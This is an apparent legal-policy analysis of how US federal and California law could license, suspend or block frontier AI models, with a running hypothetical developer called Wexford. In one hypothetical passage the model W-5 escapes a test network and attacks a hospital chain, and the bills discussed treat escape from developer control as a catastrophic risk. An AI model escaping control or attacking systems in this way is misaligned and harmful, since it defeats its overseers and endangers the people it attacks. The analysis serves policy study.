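Presidents have other broad powers over industry, most of which Congress granted for wars or foreign crises. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed them while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force. It concluded that these powers could support parts of a licensing regime, but a complete one would almost certainly need new legislation.

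Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require reports on AI models. Section 705 of the act lets the president collect information from companies for national defense, but it doesn't authorize him to withhold a model. The government has mostly used the section for one-time surveys of industries. Executive Order 14110 used it to impose a continuing duty to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including test results and the measures that protected the weights. The Commerce Department had begun to demand reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final. Critics had objected that the statute deals with production, not restriction. The institute found this unconvincing as an argument against reporting requirements.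 The objection would be much stronger against a refusal to allow a model.

Title I of the same act comes closer. It lets the president make companies fulfill defense contracts before other orders, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense. The institute considers it possible in theory, though unprecedented, for the government to allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or to order a developer to work on something other than a frontier model. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the act restricts its use in the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defense. The government used Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of masks and ventilators, but using it to reduce the number of models would go against the law's purpose of addressing shortages. In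 2019 Congress renewed the act only until September 2025, so any such order would also depend on a later extension.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The government could probably use IEEPA to bar American developers from serving named foreign companies, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The government could also set safety conditions for foreign developers that want to sell in the United States. But the act exempts "informational materials", a term that might include a chatbot's answers or even a model's weights. It also does not cover deals between Americans in which no foreigner has an interest.

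Two more powers could apply to AI developers in the United States. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a war or national emergency close or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. The institute notes that the wording might cover data center computers, but it thinks a president is unlikely to try this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in several settlements it has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. Those orders depended on harm to consumers, and the commission would struggle to argue that a model is an unfair practice because a foreign army might misuse it.

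### What the Supreme Court has done to old statutes

All these theories require a court to find a new power in an old law, and the Supreme Court has become much less willing to do that. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They should still respect a choice that Congress clearly left to the agency, which helps BIS on questions such as which technologies are dangerous, but not much on whether a conversation is an export.

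BIS could also fall back on its own regulations, which use the word "release" as the statute does. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges may defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rule. But they should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects, and BIS had told companies the opposite for more than a decade.

The major questions doctrine goes further by requiring an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it. General or ambiguous wording is not enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from relying on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to push the power industry away from coal. The Court was suspicious partly because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old law, and partly because Congress had repeatedly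 declined to create a similar program.

A general licensing regime for frontier models under export law or the Defense Production Act would have both features. It would control one of the largest industries in the country, and Congress has debated AI licensing since 2023 without enacting it. The doctrine applies less clearly to the June letter, which named two models, lasted less than three weeks and concerned national security, where judges traditionally give the executive more discretion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine should not apply in national security or foreign policy cases.

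The Court tested that idea in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA did not allow the president to impose tariffs, although he had declared emergencies and cited foreign threats. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough, and Kavanaugh dissented. The ruling shows that a claim of foreign danger does not guarantee a generous reading of the statute. But the case concerned a power to tax, which IEEPA never mentions. The act expressly lets the president prohibit transactions, so a president who used it to block foreign access to a model would have a stronger legal case than Trump had for tariffs.

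If a court reached the merits, Commerce would therefore be more likely to lose on the plain meaning of "export" than on the major questions doctrine. The doctrine would matter more if BIS tried to turn the letter into a standing requirement for every frontier developer.

### Which powers reach training at home?

Both the June letter and the GPT-5.6 request concerned finished models. A training license would have to let the government block a model before it was trained, even if an American company planned to train it in the United States on its own chips with American staff.

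| Power | What it could withhold | Could it stop domestic training? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Weights sent abroad or shown to foreign staff; foreign use, if access counts as an export | Not directly, but they could keep foreign staff away from the work |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Nothing; it only compels information | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Chips and data center capacity | Possibly, through an unprecedented use of the allocation power |
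| IEEPA | Transactions with a foreign interest | Only where the developer depends on foreign chips, money or partners |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Certain devices, in a war or national emergency | Possibly, on a reading that no court has accepted |
| FTC Act | Products of unfair or deceptive practices | Only if the training itself breaks consumer protection law |

Suppose the White House wanted to stop a hypothetical company, Wexford, the day before it began training a model called W-5. An is-informed letter could forbid Wexford from showing the model's code and weights to foreign employees. If 40 of its 100 training engineers were foreign nationals, the run might start late or go badly, but the other 60 could lawfully continue. Under IEEPA, the president could perhaps block a shipment of chips from Taiwan, but not the use of chips Wexford already owned. The president could try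 to use Title I of the Defense Production Act to redirect Wexford's data center to defense work, but Wexford would immediately challenge in court whether a law meant to increase supply allows that.

Officials would probably ask, as they did with OpenAI. Wexford could refuse and train W-5 anyway. But if it planned to sell the model abroad, it would risk getting a letter from Commerce on the day of release, after paying for the whole run.

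## What powers to refuse would new American laws create?

No current federal law gives officials a clear power to stop Wexford from training W-5 at home. Among the bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to creating one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order developers to suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require a license to train or release a model. Only one of the other federal bills would require true approval before release, and it has little chance of passing.

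| Proposal | What officials could stop | When they could stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a named model | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release | If the developer has not taken part in federal testing | Introduced September 2025 |
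| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and the release of other advanced systems | Superintelligence always; other systems until they have approval | Introduced September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use of a named model | If a federal court agrees that the risk is imminent | Leaked October 2026; Anthropic promised to revise it |
| California AB 1 | Activities covered by a state emergency order | To contain a serious incident | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
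| California SB 27 | AI research above a share of computing power, and early research use of new models | Continuously from April 2027 | Introduced December 7, 2026, with key figures blank |

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. They will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

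### Registration and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's routine duties would leave developers in charge of their own releases. A large developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement with the Commerce Department. The statement would cover the company's names, offices, owners and contacts but not its models, and the department would have no power to reject an honest one. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, less than half a percent of what Wexford pays for its chips, though the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

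The act would require licenses for outside inspectors instead. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organizations. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers.

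The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on the risks from released models and internal use. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

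But a verifier can't block a model. If Wexford's verifier found W-5's safeguards too weak, Wexford would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another 7 days to judge whether the response was enough. Commerce would receive the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill itself doesn't require Wexford to follow the verifier's advice, though later regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

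The verifier's standard also favors useful models, because it compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks. W-5 might well pass, since in the invented estimate it prevented ten times as many deaths as it caused. If the verifier concluded that W-5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

### What the Secretary would have to find

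Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The model must do so by helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

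The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That definition covers a present risk of a distant disaster. Officials could argue that any model with a material chance of enabling an attack presents such a risk from the day of its release. Wexford would answer that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Courts would probably have to decide, and the bill sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material".

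The Secretary could also use Section 8 to stop a training run, but perhaps only near the end. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and W-5 would not reach that level until about day 58 of its 69-day run. Read literally, the definition would prevent the Secretary from acting before then. A court might read the bill more broadly, since it counts a company as a frontier developer once the company has started training such a model. Even under that reading, officials would struggle to show that a barely trained model presented an imminent danger.

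### An emergency order from day to day

Suppose the act is in force and W-5 is on sale. Wexford also uses W-5 in its own research, where the model breaks out of a test network and begins attacking a hospital chain. The Secretary orders Wexford to stop all internal use of W-5 but lets the company keep serving customers. The bill allows partial orders like this. An order could also apply only to certain users, or only until Wexford adds a particular safeguard.

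The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as Wexford received it. The order would require only a preliminary determination, so the Secretary could issue it before officials finished their technical assessment. Officials would normally have to warn Wexford first and give it a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip the warning if the danger was too imminent, but would have to give the reasons in writing.

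Wexford has until day 10 to request a hearing. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until day 40 to hold the hearing and rule. Officials must show Wexford all the information they relied on, and must prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase. Federal contracting rules, which use it for suspending contractors, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the same meaning applied here, the government's burden of proof would be light. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer.

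The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, so the Secretary would have five days after the ruling to replace it with a final order. Wexford could make the provisional order lapse sooner by requesting a hearing early. If it did so on day 1 and the Secretary ruled on day 31, the provisional order would lapse seven days later, on day 38.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary issued one on day 42, it would last 90 days, until day 132. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Wexford could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and would get an answer within 14 days. If the order had stopped a training run and Wexford's chips had sat idle, 132 days would have cost about $317 million.

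Until there is a final order, a developer can sue only on constitutional grounds, not because the Secretary got the facts wrong. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order that long would also have ended before a court could examine the evidence.

After a final order, Wexford could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would remain in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This standard is deferential, because the judge would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons, not whether the judge agreed with the order. Developers would still have more recourse than under export control law, where Congress has ruled out most ordinary lawsuits of this kind.

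Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover versions of W-5 that Wexford had retrained, compressed or merged with another model. It would also cover any model developed after the order took effect and trained in substantial part on W-5's outputs, weights or internal workings. But the order would bind only Wexford, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and worked with them. A foreign rival that had independently trained a model on W-5's answers could keep using that model. Violating the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

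Section 8 would also limit the government, because its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Actions outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Another letter like the one Anthropic received, sent because a jailbreak might produce a cyberweapon, would probably be illegal. If officials cited a different danger, such as Chinese intelligence gaining access, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason.

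### Required tests and a ban on superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime in 2023, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, is more modest. The Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, and a developer that released a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to give the department their code, training data and weights on request.

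This bill would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. Wexford could cooperate fully, do badly and release W-5 anyway. The government would at least know about the danger, but it would need another law to act on it. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within a year, so the tests could later become the basis for a license.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is far stricter. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

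The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first half of this definition would be hard to apply, because AI models already exceed most people at some mental tasks and remain unreliable at others. The second half is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a developer could hardly test for it safely. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

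### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In June 2026 Dario Amodei and Anthropic asked for a broad government power, modeled on aviation rules, to block or reverse unsafe releases. The draft bill the company later circulated in Congress was much narrower.

Politico published the draft on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control, and be on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

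This differs from aviation in an important way, because the FAA can ground an airliner without first winning a lawsuit. Wexford would have to obey an order immediately under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it could keep selling W-5 until a judge acted. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so the delay might be short, but officials would need persuasive evidence ready. Even one day could be too long if Wexford was about to publish W-5's weights.

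Anthropic has an understandable reason to prefer a judge. In June, officials forced two of its models offline without publishing any technical findings, and a court would have made them explain the danger first. The FRONTIER Act also requires an explanation, but a developer might wait weeks for the full version. An order that a judge could approve the same day and review within a week would protect developers better than the Act does, without leaving a dangerous model on sale for long.

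The draft is harder to defend on outside evaluators, who would register with Commerce but would not need a license or have to meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act is stronger here because verifiers can lose their licenses for poor work. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, named the lack of a license requirement and the difficulty of blocking a model as the draft's two main weaknesses.

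Anthropic told lawmakers it would revise the draft because its wording on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, was "not precise enough". Changing that wording would not address either of Hashim's objections.

ARI has published six conditions that it says any federal law should meet. The government should have the final authority to set and enforce safety standards, and developers should not set their own. Developers should test models before release and add safeguards against any dangerous abilities. The law should clearly define a fair procedure for restricting or pausing a model, and require independent checks on compliance. It should override state laws only if it meets the other conditions, and then only narrowly.

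The FRONTIER Act, as written, satisfies most of these conditions. Its main weakness is testing, because a developer could release a model even if its verifier considered the model unsafe. ARI also wants the government to do the independent checks until a reliable private industry exists, whereas the FRONTIER Act would depend on private verifiers from the start. Anthropic's draft has a clear procedure for blocking a model, but it falls well short of the conditions on independent checks.

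### California's emergency orders

California may act sooner than Congress. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He returned to the idea of a "kill switch" in September 2026, when he told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). That month he also signed a law under which the state will certify organizations to review AI models (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

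On December 7, legislators introduced two bills that go further, AB 1 and SB 27. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports both. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another package introduced that day, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says she introduced the bill because it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1 would clearly require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

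Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. These evaluators should be more independent than the FRONTIER Act's verifiers because the developer wouldn't choose them, though they would still depend on the developer for information.

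Under AB 1, California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, according to Bauer-Kahan's summary. This suggests a narrower power than the FRONTIER Act's, because officials could not act on a forecast alone. The office could step in if W-5 had already broken into a hospital's computers, but it might not be able to if tests showed only that W-5 was capable of doing so.

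Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, provided that legislators fix some technical problems, and hopes and expects that it will pass in a similar form.

### A speed limit for AI research

SB 27 would be a new kind of control because it would slow down the research that produces new models, rather than judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, argues that competition between developers is "eclipsing safety checks", as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, but a legal limit would also apply to all its large competitors.

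In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, describe two limits that would begin on April 1, 2027. The limits would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP.

The first limit caps the share of a developer's computing power that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Suppose legislators chose 40 percent, and Wexford had 120,000 chips doing research and 80,000 serving customers. Research would account for 60 percent of its chips. Wexford could comply by moving 40,000 research chips to other work. It could also keep all its research going by adding 100,000 chips to serve customers, which would bring its total to 300,000 and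 research down to 40 percent.

A cap on the share therefore favors companies with many customers. A developer that mostly did research would have to cut back sharply, while one with a large cloud business might barely have to change. An absolute cap would avoid this problem but would be harder to set fairly for companies of different sizes. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about capping the share.

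The other limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to speed up its own AI research. The bill leaves the length blank too. During that period the developer could train, test and sell the model, and use it for safety and security. If the period were 90 days, Wexford could sell W-5 as planned, but its researchers would have to keep using an older model to build W-6 until the period ended.

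The waiting period runs from the last change to the model's weights. If Wexford retrained W-5 on day 80 to fix a safety problem, it would have to wait another 90 days. That would give Wexford a reason to postpone the fix or to add an external filter instead of retraining. Legislators could exempt small safety updates, but officials would then have to decide which updates were small.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict AI progress in other ways or require developers to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. It would have to justify each measure with formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

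Even supporters of SB 27 doubt that it would work as written. Lifland and colleagues object that developers could avoid the limits by doing research with models below the threshold. Each developer could also choose how to measure its computing power, and independent checks would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Startups could use the largest developers' models for AI research without a waiting period, and the results might reach those developers.

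Lifland and colleagues also fear that SB 27 will come too late. They expect AI to outperform human AI researchers in 2027, and the most pessimistic of them gives a median date of May, a month after the bill's limits would start. They still think the bill could, quite optimistically, gain about a year for safety research and broader agreements.

Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, but says he would not have a year earlier, because he would have worried officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That concern is still reasonable. The two figures still left blank will determine whether SB 27 is a minor inconvenience or one of the strictest limits on AI anywhere, so it is too early to judge the bill as a whole.

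### What could void a state law

Congress can expressly override, or preempt, state laws because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal ones. The president can't preempt state laws by executive order without a statute to rely on. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but most of the main federal proposals since then have included preemption.

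The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This would threaten AB 1's reporting deadlines and embedded evaluators. The audit category also includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers get approval before training or releasing a model, so a state could not create its own training license.

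SB 27's monthly reports would also be vulnerable, but its research cap and waiting period don't clearly fall within any of the three areas. AB 1's emergency orders don't either, though a developer could argue that they conflict with the federal procedure. Courts would also have to decide whether the word "new" protects existing duties under SB 53.

A broader federal proposal, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Those laws would almost certainly include SB 27. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

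Even without a federal statute, developers could argue that California was interfering with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden that trade too heavily. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on this ground.

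The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. The ruling makes AB 1 easier to defend, at least where it sets conditions for models that people use in California.

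SB 27 is more open to legal challenge because it regulates research itself. If Wexford had its headquarters in San Francisco but trained W-5 at a data center in Texas, California would be telling it how to divide up that data center's work. California could reply that it may regulate companies based in the state, but that argument would be weaker against a Seattle developer that only sold its models to Californians.

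SB 27 doesn't favor local companies, since many of the developers it would restrict are Californian. A court could still ask whether its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits, and whether a milder law could achieve the same benefits. The required findings would help the state defend any limits set by the Office of Emergency Services, but the cap and the waiting period would apply without such findings.

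Preemption is probably the greater danger to both bills, because Congress could override them with one sentence of legislation. A developer that relied on the commerce argument would have to persuade judges to weigh the risk of an AI disaster against the harm from slower research, which they would be reluctant to do.

### How long the rules would take

A new law often has little effect until an agency has written detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its standards for developers and verifiers. The department would have to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and then publish a final rule. The White House normally reviews significant rules before the proposal and again before the final version. Each review can take up to 90 days, so two full reviews would use all 180 days.

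The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. Agencies can skip the public comment period when they have good cause, but courts allow this only in narrow circumstances, and a deadline from Congress usually doesn't count as good cause by itself.

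If Commerce met its deadline and licensed the first verifier six months later, the largest developers would then have another year to hire one, so verification could begin two years after Congress passed the law. If the rules took four years, verification might not begin for five and a half years, and developers would release several generations of models in that time. The ban on new state obligations has no such delay, so states could lose their authority over audits years before federal audits began. ARI favors letting states keep their full authority until a strong federal system is working.

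California faces a different obstacle, because ordinary state laws take effect in January of the year after they pass. SB 27 would need to pass as an urgency measure, with two thirds of each house in favor, to take effect on April 1. The legislature doesn't begin its main work until January 4, which leaves less than three months for committees to fill in the blanks, both houses to vote and the governor to sign.

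The Secretary could issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act at once because section 8 doesn't depend on new rules. A final order would have to include a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for testing the kind of danger involved. Until the department published them, the Secretary could keep W-5 out of use for months without a technical assessment.

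## Would free speech or due process law block a refusal?

The Constitution probably would not stop Congress from requiring Wexford to get a license before it trains W-5. Wexford would have a better constitutional case if officials refused to let it release W-5 because of what the model's answers might contain, and a stronger one if they refused because its chief executive had criticized them. These are predictions, since no American court has yet ruled on a license to train or release an AI model.

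The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" against federal and state governments. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to follow a fair procedure, called due process, before it takes away anyone's liberty or property. Developers can rely on either amendment even where Congress has ruled out ordinary lawsuits, as it has for most export control decisions.

### Which parts of a model are speech?

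The free speech argument is weakest for chips. They are manufactured goods, and a rule about who may buy them doesn't normally raise a free speech issue, even though people write with computers. Wexford's lawyers would still cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink, so in one year only 11 publishers had to pay. A compute threshold would also apply to only a handful of large companies. But Minnesota had singled out the press, while AI chips are also used to forecast the weather and design drugs.

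Training consists of calculations that express nothing by themselves. Wexford's best argument is that the law protects making speech as well as publishing it, which is why several federal appeals courts have upheld a right to film police officers in public. That argument works only if the weights or the model's answers count as speech.

The code that engineers write to run the training has a much better claim to free speech protection because of three cases about older software. In the first, *Bernstein v. United States*, the State Department told a Berkeley graduate student that he needed an export license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1 in 1999. It held the license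 requirement unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The panel's opinion is not binding, because the full court withdrew it in order to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor in Ohio challenged a license requirement for putting encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was valid.

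In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked DVD copy protection. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order barring him from posting it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it conveyed.

These cases would help a Wexford engineer who wanted to publish the company's training code. They would help Wexford much less if the government only refused to let it run the code on 50,000 chips, because its engineers could still show the code to anyone. Wexford would probably keep the code secret, which would make it hard to argue that the refusal had stopped it from communicating. Mark and Scher also note that Bernstein worked in a university, and that restrictions on a company's commercial code raise different concerns.

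Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, and universities teach some of them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one at a time. They compare a model with a skyscraper, which can be a work of art, but whose fire exits and foundations aren't protected just because architects communicate through drawings. They admit that critics can reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts are harder to separate than a building's.

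Their conclusion is plausible, but they overstate how well the precedents support it. They compare weights to object code, which is meant for computers, and read *Bernstein* as denying it protection. The panel left that question open because Snuffle was not in object code. The *Corley* court said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. A better reason to deny protection to W-5's weights is that Wexford doesn't use them to communicate anything to anyone. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a stronger claim, though the government could still answer, as in *Corley*, that it is restricting what the weights do.

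### Who is speaking when a model answers?

W-5 produces text, which the First Amendment protects more reliably than anything else Wexford makes. But that protection normally belongs to a speaker. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, which Mark and Scher discuss, the law professor Peter Salib argues that no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers, because the developer doesn't know what the model will write, the user has only asked for it, and the model has no rights.

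Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, argues from the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, not those of the foreign senders. Volokh notes that the law also protects the words of dead people for the sake of their readers. On this view, W-5's users would have a right to read its answers even if nobody had a right to produce them.

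Mark and Scher object that having a listener isn't enough to make something speech, since the crash of a falling tree isn't speech even if somebody hears it. They think speech requires a person who intends to convey something, so they expect courts to protect what people say by using a model as a tool, but not to treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own. This would protect a candidate who has W-5 draft a campaign speech, but it would be less help to an agent's developer if the agent writes and publishes things that no user had in mind.

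Volokh has the stronger argument about ordinary questions and answers. If outputs had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots from criticizing it, and judges would almost certainly look for a way to stop that. But his argument doesn't cover everything a model does. When W-5 breaks into a company's network, the break-in is no more speech than a burglary is, even though W-5 carries it out by typing commands.

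Courts have only begun to consider these questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company replied that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let the lawsuit continue and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the words were speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which is the kind of argument Volokh makes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of a California law on personalized social media feeds in force, partly because it could not tell whether the algorithms behind all those feeds were expressive.

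The Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is more useful to the government. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, since about 170 million Americans used the app to communicate, but upheld the law. Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data about Americans, and that reason didn't depend on what anyone said on TikTok. An official who withheld W-5 because foreign spies might steal it could make a similar argument.

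Some export and sanctions rules already protect the flow of information. The Harvard Law Review post on Fable 5 says the exemptions for published software and for "informational materials" reflect First Amendment values. Legion LegalTech cited the informational materials exemption in its lawsuit over Fable 5, which ended without a ruling.

### Permission before publication

Requiring a license to release a model would be a prior restraint if the model's outputs were speech. A prior restraint is a ban or permission requirement that applies before anyone speaks. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterward, because the public never learns what the government blocked.

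In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration asked courts to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

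In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. He did so partly because the Atomic Energy Act restricted such information and partly because he thought a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. The case shows that a judge may allow a prior restraint when the feared harm is large enough. It is weak authority, because the government dropped it after a newspaper published similar information, and no appeals court reviewed the order.

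Both cases were about orders against particular articles. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a law that classified AI research the same way, so the government would have to meet something like Stewart's standard. Courts might also apply that standard if an agency gave Wexford a license on condition that it never published its training methods. They would probably judge a general licensing system for models by different rules, which the Supreme Court developed for film censorship.

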